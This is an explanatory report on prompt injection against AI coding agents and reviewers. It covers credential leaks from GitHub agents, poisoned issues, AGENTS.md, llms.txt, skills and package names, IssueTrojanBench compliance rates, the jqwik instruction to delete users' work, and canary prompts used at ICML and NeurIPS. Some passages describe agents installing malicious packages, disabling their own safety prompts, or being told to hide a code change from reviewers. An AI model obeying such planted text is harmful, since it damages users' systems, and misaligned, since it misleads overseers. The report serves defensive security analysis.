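In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a similar weakness in three agents that run on GitHub. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for security flaws, Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine coding tasks, and GitHub's own Copilot Agent works on issues developers assign to it. The researchers got all three to reveal credentials by planting text in titles, issues and comments, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

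The Anthropic and Google agents could start without anyone at the project doing anything. Copilot needed a developer to assign it the issue first, but the planted text was invisible on the page the developer would have looked at before deciding.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. Their fixes were narrow:

| Company | Bounty | Response |
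|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the instructions that Gemini receives |
| GitHub | $500 | Classed the problem as a known limitation of the design |

Guan objects that Google left its agent's tools unchanged, and that Anthropic removed one tool instead of granting only those needed for a security review. He expects the attack to work against Anthropic's agent again with different wording, although he did not try to fully bypass the fix. His objection seems right, since extra warnings in a prompt rely on the same model that failed to resist the attack.

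The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published a security advisory or gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Developers using an older version might never learn that they were exposed, because security scanners look for catalogue entries. Reducing an agent's permissions is an ordinary software change, and a company can announce which version includes it, even if the flaws themselves should arguably be treated differently from ordinary bugs because they come from how the model behaves and no update removes them for good.

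*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) examines the Anthropic software that Cline had used for its triage agent. By default, the software could read and change a project's code, issues and automated jobs. It was meant to let only people who could already change the project start the agent. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the check also trusted a type of account that outsiders can create, so a stranger could start the agent and supply the text it read. Anthropic's own project for this software ran the same kind of agent, so an intruder might have altered the software and reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

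His second finding was that Anthropic's example of a triage agent used a setting that let anyone start it. Many projects had copied the example. Anthropic's documentation warned against the setting except for agents with extremely limited permissions, such as those that only label issues. RyotaK considers even this exception too broad, because an agent that can label issues on GitHub can usually also edit or delete them, and it always has the key to the project's Anthropic account. Cline's agent used the same setting. RyotaK reported the problem on 17 January, exactly a month before the unauthorised Cline release.

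Anthropic made several rounds of changes between February and April. It stopped showing a public summary through which the agent could leak secrets, limited what the agent could do with GitHub's command-line tool, and withheld credentials from programs the agent starts. It also made the agent ignore issues edited after the agent starts. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity, paid $4,800 in all, and lists the fixes under version 1.0.94.

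RyotaK demonstrated the takeover only in his own test projects, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it to attack Anthropic's software. He still advises projects not to let outsiders start the agent, because he has reported about 50 other ways around Claude Code's permission system. A few days after his report, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) described another way planted text could be used to reach secrets through the same software under certain conditions. It also described Anthropic's fix.

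At least one attempt on a real project is known to have failed. In late February an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw was testing projects at Microsoft, the software company Datadog and elsewhere for badly configured automation. The Hacker News reports that when the attacker planted text for a code reviewer based on Claude, the model identified the attempt and did not comply.

### How often people try it

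Researchers' demonstrations don't show how often other people plant such text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub. Their data included every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, and a partial archive going back to August 2025. They looked for text that GitHub does not display to people but an agent receives in full. Language models then picked out passages that seemed written for AI systems, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 candidates by hand.

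The study found 2,281 examples of text meant for AI systems, of which 43 were attacks, or about one attack in 3.3 million items. Manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 final candidates that the language models had labelled as attacks. The other 11 attacks came from candidates that the models had put in a different category.

Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had written for their own agents. For example, one agent might leave a note claiming a task so that the others would not start on it. Anyone who can comment could imitate these notes, and 47 of them recorded an approval or a skipped check, which would be useful to forge. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the software that reads the notes checks who wrote them.

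The attacks were rare but often carefully aimed. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one for triage. Nineteen were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or the exact fields it fills in, so whoever wrote them must have studied how the project had set up the agent. The copied phrases that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web showed much less evidence of such preparation.

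Nakibly and Babo sorted the 43 by what their authors wanted:

- Nineteen tried to obtain passwords, access tokens or other secrets.
- Sixteen tried to get the agent to do something for the author's benefit. Eleven of these were copies of one issue that a single account had posted in its own projects, asking any agent that worked on it to promote the account's other work.
- Eight tried to change the agent's verdict. In one, a planted note told Microsoft's triage agent that the issue had already passed review.

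Some of the authors may have been researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security testers use to confirm that an attack has worked, but a thief could use the same services. The accounts were also not obviously disposable. Those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of posting.

The true number of attacks is higher, because the search covered only text hidden from people. Khan's demonstration against the copy of Cline used a visible issue title, so Nakibly and Babo would not have counted an attack like it.

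On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their planted text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the issue. The account that had posted the eleven copies made most of the other deletions. Maintainers had closed some of the remaining issues, which marks them as dealt with but leaves the text where another agent can read it.

### How coding agents respond to malicious issues

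Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by giving each one to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model acted as the agent that the attack targeted. The researchers recorded the actions it tried to take but did not let it carry them out. They counted an action as compliance only if the model did not also try to take it when they removed the hidden text.

Four of the models never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, complied in eight cases, or 19%. Seven of those cases were attacks on triage agents. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the other four models' resistance is only partly reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four, also gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which stops the attack but leaves the issue for a person to sort.

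*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), a benchmark published in July, produced a far higher figure. It tested how coding agents handle issues that ask for something harmful as part of an ordinary-looking task. The researchers turned six real issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious versions, which varied in the harmful action requested, the wording and layout, and where the request appeared (in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF, a website, the source code or the description of an image). They ran every version on six combinations of model and agent, using Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex Desktop, for a total of 4,176 runs.

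The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%. Results differed widely by action, according to a blog post on the benchmark, *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026):

| Requested action | Share of runs in which the agent did it |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious software package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings to turn off safety prompts | 84.7% |
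| Leave behind a hidden script that would run later | 59.8% |
| Overload the computer with thousands of processes | 24.9% |

The post also gives rates for individual combinations, from 41.1% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.8% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex. Singh and colleagues found that Sonnet was more selective than the OpenAI models and tended to block the actions that could do the most damage.

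The 66.5% is a poor estimate of what would happen to a randomly chosen project. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* points out that all the versions came from six issues in two projects, and that every run used the same developer request. The number of runs also makes the evidence look broader than it is. According to the blog post, moving the malicious text, translating it or changing its appearance made almost no difference to the result, so many of the 696 versions were nearly repeats of the same test.

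Several differences between the tests probably explain why Singh and colleagues measured 66.5% while the five models in the other test complied in under 4% of runs. Nakibly and Babo used newer models and real attacks, which were often crude or contained open requests for secrets. Singh and colleagues tested instructions to install a package, which coding agents do every day. The agents' jobs also differed. A triage agent only has to sort an issue, but a developer who tells a coding agent to resolve one has asked it to follow the issue's directions, at least up to a point. The user's request made a similar difference in Andrews's tests of planted headers.

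Almost all the refusals in the benchmark came from the models, and the agent software around them added little protection. The blog post argues that Codex CLI, a version of OpenAI's agent that Singh and colleagues did not test, would add more. By default it has no network access, so it could not download a malicious package even if the model tried to. The argument holds for downloads, though the post cites no test. It is weaker for a hidden script saved among the project's files, which a coding agent must be able to change to do its job.

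## Documentation, instruction files and package metadata

A coding agent reads a good deal of text that its user never mentions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a supplier's payment service to an online shop. The agent first loads any standing instructions the shop's developers keep for AI systems. It then finds the supplier's documentation, looks for the name of the right package, perhaps reads its description in a registry, and installs it. If the installation fails, the agent reads the error message and tries to fix the problem. Somebody could plant text at any of these points.

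### What the agent reads and why it trusts it

Developers usually put standing instructions for AI agents, such as which tools to use and how to run the project's tests, in a plain-text file called AGENTS.md. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md files before doing any other work, keeps them for the whole session and treats them as trusted instructions.

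A supplier can publish a file called llms.txt for agents that visit its website. It contains a short summary of the site and links to the most useful pages, so that a model doesn't have to read the whole site. Software companies often add installation steps. Unlike robots.txt, the file doesn't set crawling permissions. It is an informal convention, though Google added a check for it to one of its website-testing tools in May 2026. Southern (2026), in *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents*, reports an August update that makes it easier for agents to find plain-text versions of pages.

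Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* analyses about 584,000 llms.txt files. Almost 45% listed an address where agents could connect to a service, and 6.6% contained terms of use or copyright notices, neither of which is part of the convention. Another 2.5% came from parked domains, which have no real site, and promoted those domains to agents. A small share contained instructions for the model reading the file.

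An agent has better reason to follow text in these places than a stranger's comment on a web page. The people running a project are supposed to write its AGENTS.md file. A supplier should know how to install its own product, and an agent that refused to follow installation steps would be of little use. OpenAI's rule that a web page has no authority unless someone grants it gives little protection here, because a developer who asks for the supplier's product has more or less granted it. But the agent is trusting the place where it found the text, and often can't tell who wrote the text or whether it is still correct. Even the genuine author may plant text, as happened in a release of jqwik, a testing tool for Java.

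Coding agents trust error messages in a similar way, because fixing errors is part of their job. Falcon Internet describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a project containing no malware produced a plausible error. The planted material looked like a fault to repair rather than an instruction, and Claude Code ran a program from outside the project while trying to fix it.

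### Names that nobody had registered

In August 2026 Alon Hertz, a researcher at Pandex, reported that companies' documentation was directing agents to packages and web addresses that did not exist. He started with about 15,000 companies, including defence contractors, large technology firms and members of the Fortune 500, and collected llms.txt files and their longer versions from 6,214 working domains. He then checked whether an outsider could claim the packages, domains and subdomains that the files directed readers to use.

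On 120 of the sites, about 2% of the domains he searched, anyone could claim at least one of the names. Some of the names were probably typos or belonged to packages that had since moved or closed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds that a language model may have invented others while writing the documentation.

Hertz registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them. The packages only reported when someone installed them. According to 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, the first report came within four minutes, from what Hertz says was the network of a Fortune 500 company. A second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, writes that dozens more reports came from large firms and startups.

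Published accounts of the study disagree on some of the figures. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* quotes Pandex directly:

| | Tom's Hardware and 三村 | TechRadar and Heaton |
|---|---|---|
| Files collected | 8,565 | 8,265 |
| Problems found | About 237 references to names an outsider could claim | 120 files, containing 227 installation commands by Heaton's count |
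| First contact | Within four minutes | Within an hour |

The two totals for files collected differ by one digit, so one is probably a misprint. TechRadar took its account from the news site Ars Technica, and Heaton cites TechRadar, so their agreement on 8,265 is weak evidence for that figure. The other differences may not be contradictions, because a reference can be a domain rather than an installation command, and a contact within four minutes is also within an hour.

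None of these accounts gives the number of agents. TechRadar's "a few dozen more" seems to refer to companies, each of which may run many agents. The evidence that agents were responsible is better. Heaton reports that the packages recorded which program had started each installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. This record is more informative than the download count in the Cline incident.

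The record of an installation does not show where the agent found the name. The same mistake could have been in the supplier's ordinary documentation, or a person could have typed it. Hertz also tested five setups of leading models with two agent programs. In some cases, agents given only a supplier's name looked up the official documentation on their own and installed the unregistered package. Documentation can therefore lead an agent to install such a package, but the contacts from companies don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other agents read the same files and installed nothing.

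Hertz took several steps to avoid harm. He did not use his packages to get further into a company's systems, stay on its computers or take its data, and he withheld the companies' names while they corrected their documentation. Registering the package names kept criminals from using them. But his code ran inside other companies' networks, apparently without their agreement, which some of them may have found alarming.

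Clerk, a company that provides login systems, had documentation for AI agents that mentioned a command from one of its tools. An outsider had published an npm package with the same name as the command, and the package sent information about the user's computer elsewhere. An agent without Clerk's tool installed could therefore have downloaded the malicious package by following Clerk's instructions. Clerk has since changed the documentation to name the correct package. The malicious package's existence doesn't prove that an agent installed it, or that its publisher got the name from Clerk's documentation.

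The companies had written the instructions in these files themselves, so strictly speaking nobody had planted text. The danger was that an outsider could control what the instructions pointed to. This makes the problem harder for a model to detect. Training it to ignore strangers' instructions would not help, because the supplier is entitled to say how to install its product. The fraudsters that Zscaler investigated had to build a fake documentation site and get it into search results, whereas here an attacker could have relied on the real site. Package signing would not be enough either, because whoever registers an abandoned name can sign what they publish under it.

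An unregistered package or domain name resembles a data void because the first person to fill it faces no competition, but it is much easier to close. A company can automatically check whether every package and domain in its documentation exists and belongs to the right owner. TechRadar also recommends that agents stop treating documentation as something to execute, but doubts that this will happen soon.

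### How many agents use llms.txt

Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28% of the domains it studied published an llms.txt file, but that only about 1,100 of roughly 38,000 valid files, or 3%, received any traffic. Ahrefs, which sells tools for analysing web traffic, warns that its customers are more technical than most site owners, so 28% is probably too high for the web as a whole.

Coding agents made 10% of the requests, more than AI training crawlers (5%) or chat assistants (2%), according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the same data. Tools that audit or study llms.txt files made 12%. The typical file is therefore a poor place to plant text. This is consistent with Hertz's finding, because a coding agent has a reason to visit the few sites that document software its user wants to install. Someone trying to reach agents would gain more from one widely used software supplier's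 file than from thousands of files that nobody opens.

An intruder who altered such a file might also go unnoticed for some time. An audit by webhosting.today (2026) found that 110 hosting and infrastructure companies published an llms.txt file, and concluded that none of them had a control that would detect a change to it. That conclusion is probably too strong, because an outside audit can establish that a file has no signature but can't rule out that someone at the company checks it. The finding also isn't evidence that anyone has altered the files.

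### The planted file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) reviews the report and separates what the company found from what it reproduced.

Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security followed an alert to a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained an instruction to install an npm package that belonged to a known malware campaign. Forever says it stopped the customer's AI agent before any of the package's code ran. If that is right, the agent had read the planted text and begun to comply while working for a real user. The account relies on Forever's own report, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack.

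It is unclear how much damage the package would have done. The campaign's malware was for Windows, but the planted text relied on a macOS feature. By 26 October npm listed only a security placeholder under the package's name.

Nobody knows who planted the file or how it got there. Forever showed that a web page could have saved it to the Downloads folder without the user clicking on anything. The news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox displayed a notice but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first. The demonstration shows that this method works, but not that anyone used it against the customer, who could also have downloaded the file along with something else.

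The file could have no effect until someone started an agent in that folder. If Codex can't identify a project, it looks for instructions in the folder where it starts, so it would follow a file that is harmless to a person browsing their downloads. Weizman says that people run agents there to tidy up or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever reports that about half its customers do so. But if a customer is a company with hundreds of developers, one developer doing this would be enough for the company to be counted, so the share of people who do it could be far smaller.

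Forever also tested the original file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the company ran the real package only once. The planted text also got Codex to change its own settings, so the effect would have carried over to later sessions in other folders. Forever attributes the success to the file's calm, reasonable tone, which fits OpenAI's observation that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering.

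The company wrote a different file to test Claude Code. It was designed to send the agent's traffic through a server Forever controlled, and it exposed a login token in about half the attempts. Forever considers Claude harder to fool than Codex, but the two rates are weak evidence for this, because the files differed in wording and aim, and no real attacker is known to have used the second one.

A software component could also create such a file, as NVIDIA demonstrated in April 2026 with a compromised library (code that other programs reuse). When the library detected that it was running under Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to slow down the developer's program and omit the change from its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack added little to the existing danger of a compromised library.

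OpenAI is right that a malicious library can already run code on the developer's computer and could do damage without the agent's help. But a reviewer who would be suspicious of an odd change from an unknown library may accept it from an agent that the team uses every day, especially if the summary doesn't mention it. OpenAI's argument also doesn't apply to a file that arrives in a Downloads folder from a web page, because the attacker has no code running on the computer until the agent follows the file's instructions.

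David advises users to start agents only in folders whose contents they control, and to treat instruction files as carefully as code. For a shared project, this would mean that someone reviews a change to AGENTS.md before agents follow it.

### README files, skills and package descriptions

Most software projects have a README, a file that introduces the project and explains how to set it up. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions in these files got AI agents to send sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a study of 314 planted texts in which attempts to make the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor run malicious commands succeeded up to 84% of the time.

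Both figures are maximums, so the average rates were presumably lower. The researchers also wrote the planted text themselves, and the figures measure what could happen when an agent reads a malicious project, not how common such projects are. The figures do suggest that the high rates in Singh and colleagues' tests using issues were not specific to issue trackers.

There is more evidence of real attempts involving skills, which are small packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. People share skills through public marketplaces, much as they share software through npm. On 1 February 2026 Levi found nine malicious skills on the marketplace ClawdHub. The same person or group had published all nine, which together had about 6,880 downloads.

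Skills are an obvious target because users install them so that the agent will follow them. An attacker doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data or get it past a search engine. Levi found malicious instructions that someone had planted where agents would load them. Given the download count, some agents probably did load them, but the count doesn't show how many carried them out.

Mistakes can spread through skills too. An article reposted on longform.social describes a collection of skills for updating old software that someone wrote with a language model. Two of them told agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which the model had made up. The name spread to 237 projects on GitHub, though that count doesn't show how many agents followed the instruction. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido then registered the name in January 2026. As with Hertz's unregistered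 names, no one intended harm, but a criminal who registered the package first could have supplied code to any agent that followed the skill.

The evidence on package descriptions is weaker and comes mainly from demonstrations. In *Your Agent Can't Read the Code It's Running*, jeybird248 explains that an agent with many tools available first retrieves a shortlist, then chooses from it based on the tools' descriptions, without checking the code. Someone could crowd a good tool off the shortlist with near-copies, or write a description that the model prefers. The same reasoning applies to packages in a registry. jeybird248 maintains that attackers already exploit these weaknesses, but a misleading description in a registry does not prove that it changed an agent's choice. It would often be hard to establish that a description was meant for AI readers, because people also write flattering descriptions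 to attract human users.

Some malicious packages reportedly carry text aimed at automated reviewers. Researchers at the AI Now Institute have demonstrated that an agent asked to check an outside library for security problems can end up running an attacker's code.

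## Text planted by owners and authors

In May 2026 Johannes Link, the maintainer of a free Java testing library called jqwik, released a version containing an instruction for AI coding agents to delete its users' work. Link opposes the use of AI in programming and wrote the instruction himself. An agent can learn to distrust a stranger's comment in an issue, but this instruction came from someone entitled to change the library.

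### The message in jqwik 1.10.0

jqwik tests a program by generating many different inputs and checking that a stated rule holds for all of them. Link published version 1.10.0 on Maven Central, a public registry for Java packages, on 25 May. Each time someone ran their tests, the library printed an extra line telling AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code, then erased it from the screen of anyone watching in a terminal. The line remained in the logs of automated build systems and in the output that coding agents read. An agent trying to fix a failed test would have had good reason to read that output closely.

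Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, reported the line two days later. According to *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), published by the security company Snyk, Batllet noticed it in build logs after an automated update, then took the package apart to confirm where it came from. OSnews, which is more sympathetic to Link, writes that somebody's AI tool ran into the instruction and that the complaints on jqwik's issue tracker were AI-generated. Both accounts may be partly right, since Batllet also reported that Claude Code had flagged the line.

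It is unclear how much Link disclosed at first. Snyk says the original release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour, and Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* calls the change undocumented. At some point the notes for 1.10.0 included a warning, under "Breaking Changes", that strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents. Even if that warning was there from the start, it would not have led anyone to expect an instruction to delete files. After Batllet's report, Link added the instruction's full wording to the notes and explained that he erased the line from terminals to avoid disturbing human readers. The source code had been public all along, and the new function's name made clear that it printed a message for coding agents.

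No agent is known to have obeyed the instruction. In the one documented encounter, Claude Code flagged it the first time it ran the tests, refused to act on it and traced it to the jqwik package. One refusal is little evidence of how other agents behaved, and a developer whose tests disappeared might not have known why. Some readers commenting on Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* wrote as if data had already been deleted. Snyk advised anyone who had run an agent with jqwik 1.10.0 to look for unexplained deletions in their version control, the system that records changes to a project's files. Most developers could also use version control to restore what they had lost, except for recent work they had not yet saved to it.

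By the afternoon of 29 May, jqwik's website was telling people to stop using version 1.10.0. Its replacement, 1.10.1, contains a message telling agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, but no longer telling them to delete anything. The message is now visible by default. Snyk says a new setting hides it from the terminal, while Gizmodo, as quoted by Slashdot, says the setting turns it off.

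Batllet removed jqwik from the affected project, and a maintainer of pgjdbc, which connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, said he would look for another testing library. One Slashdot reader published a copy of jqwik without the instruction. Link told Ars Technica that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

### Earlier protest software

Maintainers had used their own packages to protest before. Left-pad's author in 2016 and chef-sugar's author in 2019 withdrew their packages from public registries, which broke software that relied on them. In January 2022 the maintainer of the npm packages colors and faker released sabotaged versions, and programs that used colors got stuck in an endless loop. Two months later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses.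 Other packages, including es5-ext, event-source-polyfill and styled-components, only displayed anti-war messages.

jqwik also only displayed a message, but the message asked for destruction of the kind that node-ipc carried out itself. Whether anything happened depended on the program that read it. The anti-war messages were meant for people, and their authors wanted as many people as possible to see them. Link's was meant for machines, and he removed it from the place where a person was most likely to be looking. Snyk considers this the first clear case of a maintainer turning prompt injection against the people who depend on a package.

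Security scanners are poorly suited to detecting this because they look for packages that contact unknown servers, change files or disguise their code, and jqwik 1.10.0 did none of those things. It printed a sentence, as testing libraries routinely do. Package signing could not flag it either, because the genuine maintainer had released it in the usual way. Snyk adds that the case doesn't fit the public catalogue of vulnerabilities well, since Link acted deliberately and the weakness was in the agents.

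### Open resistance and hidden instructions

Link had argued in earlier writing that generative AI does more harm than good, citing its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and questionable treatment of intellectual property. He believes that a software project is entitled to oppose it, and in the discussion with Batllet he called the line "openly communicated resistance". Others also want to keep AI systems away, and have posted thousands of defensive notices on websites.

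Some Slashdot readers defended Link. They argued that a printed sentence is harmless in itself, and that an agent that deletes files because of one would just as readily send its user's passwords to a thief. In their view, the developer who gave such an agent access to the files is responsible for the damage, and Link did everyone a service by exposing the weakness.

They are right that such an agent is unsafe, but that doesn't justify the way Link exposed it. Batllet objected to "a maximally destructive instruction with no qualifications, no opt-out" and no request to warn the user first, but not to maintainers excluding coding agents or even testing whether agents respected the exclusion. An agent that obeyed would have destroyed its user's work without harming the AI companies Link objects to.

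The users most at risk were also ones Link had less reason to oppose. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, only a small, cheap model ever complied. If the same was true of jqwik, a subscriber to one of the best commercial models was fairly safe, and the danger was greater for someone who ran a small model on their own computer, perhaps out of dislike for the big AI companies.

One Slashdot commenter recalled a gentler warning. Someone noticed strangers installing software from a collection meant for personal use, and added an update that replaced their desktop background with a warning about untrusted sources. The update demonstrated the danger but changed only the background. Link could have told agents to stop work and explain to their users that the project does not want AI systems to use it.

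HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, was sympathetic to Link's frustration. He acknowledged that developers had put destructive code in their packages for political reasons before, but said jqwik "just seems mean", according to TechSpot. He pointed to the hidden message and the likely loss of tests that users had written themselves. Developers rarely read the code changes in routine updates to a testing library, because they assume its maintainer isn't working against them. A maintainer who breaks that assumption gives them reason to distrust later updates too, including security fixes.

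The later disclosure addresses only part of this objection. It informed people who read release notes, but Batllet had received the version through an automated update, and other projects may get jqwik as a dependency of another package. It also left version 1.10.0 unchanged, so the library still issued the deletion request without warning and hid it from the person at the terminal, who was best placed to stop the agent. Link's explanation that hiding it spared human readers a distraction is weak, because most people would accept one extra line to learn that their tests were at risk.

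The new version addresses more of the objection than the disclosure did, because the message is visible and no longer destructive. It could still do harm, because an agent that followed the instruction to ignore jqwik's results might miss a real bug and tell its user that the program works. An instruction to stop and tell the user would avoid this.

### Requests for favourable reviews

Researchers have planted text in their own papers for personal advantage. In 2025, journalists at Nikkei, and then at Nature and elsewhere, found hidden requests for positive reviews in papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. *Prompt Injection in Peer Review* reports that dozens of papers contained them. The requests were addressed to AI systems, in case reviewers gave a paper to a chatbot instead of judging it themselves. Many publishers forbid reviewers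 from doing this.

The discoveries do not show whether any of these requests worked, and reviewers who broke the rules by using a chatbot would have little reason to help find out.

A request for praise benefits the author as long as nobody notices it, even if, as an author might argue, it affects only reviewers who are already misbehaving. An author who simply wanted to catch those reviewers could ask for a harmless marker in the review instead. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that a covert marker, such as a made-up citation, may be the most ethical defence against AI-written reviews. An ordinary phrase seems a better choice, because a made-up citation could mislead an editor who thought it was real. The post blames authors, reviewers and editors, and recommends giving reviewers more support and better incentives.

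The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes a similar distinction. It forbids authors to manipulate reviews with planted text, and may reject the paper or all its authors' submissions. It allows hidden instructions intended to detect AI use, and its organisers planted some themselves in 2026.

### Detecting AI-written reviews at ICML

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers did this. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

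The organisers planted an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any AI system that reviewed it to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer who hadn't seen the instruction could use both only by coincidence.

The chance of such a coincidence is easy to estimate. Suppose a review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases. The probability that both chosen phrases are among those ten is:

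(10 ÷ 170,000) × (9 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 1 in 321 million

Coincidental matches are more likely across tens of thousands of reviews, so the organisers also calculated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A. It was one in 10,000. This is a major advantage over general AI-text detectors, which ICML did not use. Those detectors judge whether writing resembles a machine's and can mistake a person's style for it.

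The calculation covers only the chance that the phrases appeared by coincidence. A reviewer might also find the instruction and quote the phrases to complain about them, so a person checked every flagged review. The check could not show how much a reviewer had relied on AI, but Policy A banned even slight use. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

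The organisers found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke the policy. These made up about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the share among reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI must have been higher. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers and all their reviews from the conference, because more than half of each person's reviews had broken the policy.

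Reviewers who had their own papers at the conference received the heaviest penalty. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with a submission, and ICML rejected 497 papers associated with them, about 2% of all submissions. Machine-learning papers usually have several authors, so many people probably lost a chance to present their work because of what a colleague did. Authors whose papers lost a review could also suffer, since the conference might have to find a replacement late in the process.

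Few cases of planted text offer such strong evidence that AI systems followed it in ordinary use. The organisers knew exactly which phrases they had planted, and 795 reviews could not plausibly have included the right pair by coincidence.

Before the submission deadline, the organisers had found that most models they tried followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues measured only 3.9% for web pages in plain text, but the requests were very different. ICML asked for a harmless phrase in a review the model was already writing, so the model could comply without abandoning its task or doing anything suspicious.

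The 80% figure is not the share of AI-written reviews that ICML caught. Reviewers could remove the instruction before using a chatbot or rewrite the answer afterwards, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave the paper to a chatbot and copied out its answer.

ICML's test also relies on models obeying instructions planted in a paper, a weakness that AI companies are trying to fix. A model that followed OpenAI's rule on quoted text would review the paper and leave out the planted phrases. As models get better at ignoring such instructions, the test will catch fewer people.

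### Objections from NeurIPS reviewers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, used planted instructions later in 2026. It allows reviewers to use AI for background research but bans them from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports a mistake that ICML's error rate does not cover.

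Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can reveal hidden text. When he saw an instruction in the first paper, he assumed that its authors were trying to cheat and recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion among other researchers. His suspicion was reasonable because authors had planted such requests the year before.

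The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers. But a reviewer who saw the text and didn't contact them could still have marked down an innocent author, and Auer thinks this may have happened to other papers. ICML's calculation of one chance in 10,000 applies to reviewers wrongly accused of using AI and doesn't cover authors wrongly accused of planting text.

ICML's figure may not apply to accusations against NeurIPS reviewers either. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey said she found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and in the organisers' copy of her own. Many human reviewers might write the phrases that The Transmitter prints as examples. If NeurIPS used one fixed set of phrases for every paper, it lost much of the protection that ICML got from random selection. The organisers say that discussing their method would make it less effective.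 They have not explained it, so outsiders can't calculate the risk.

Auer also objects on principle, arguing that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Atito thinks hidden instructions do little about the larger problems of peer review and put too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving reviews copied from a chatbot. He is defending his own project, but researchers who submit papers also have a claim to the honest review that the conference promised them.

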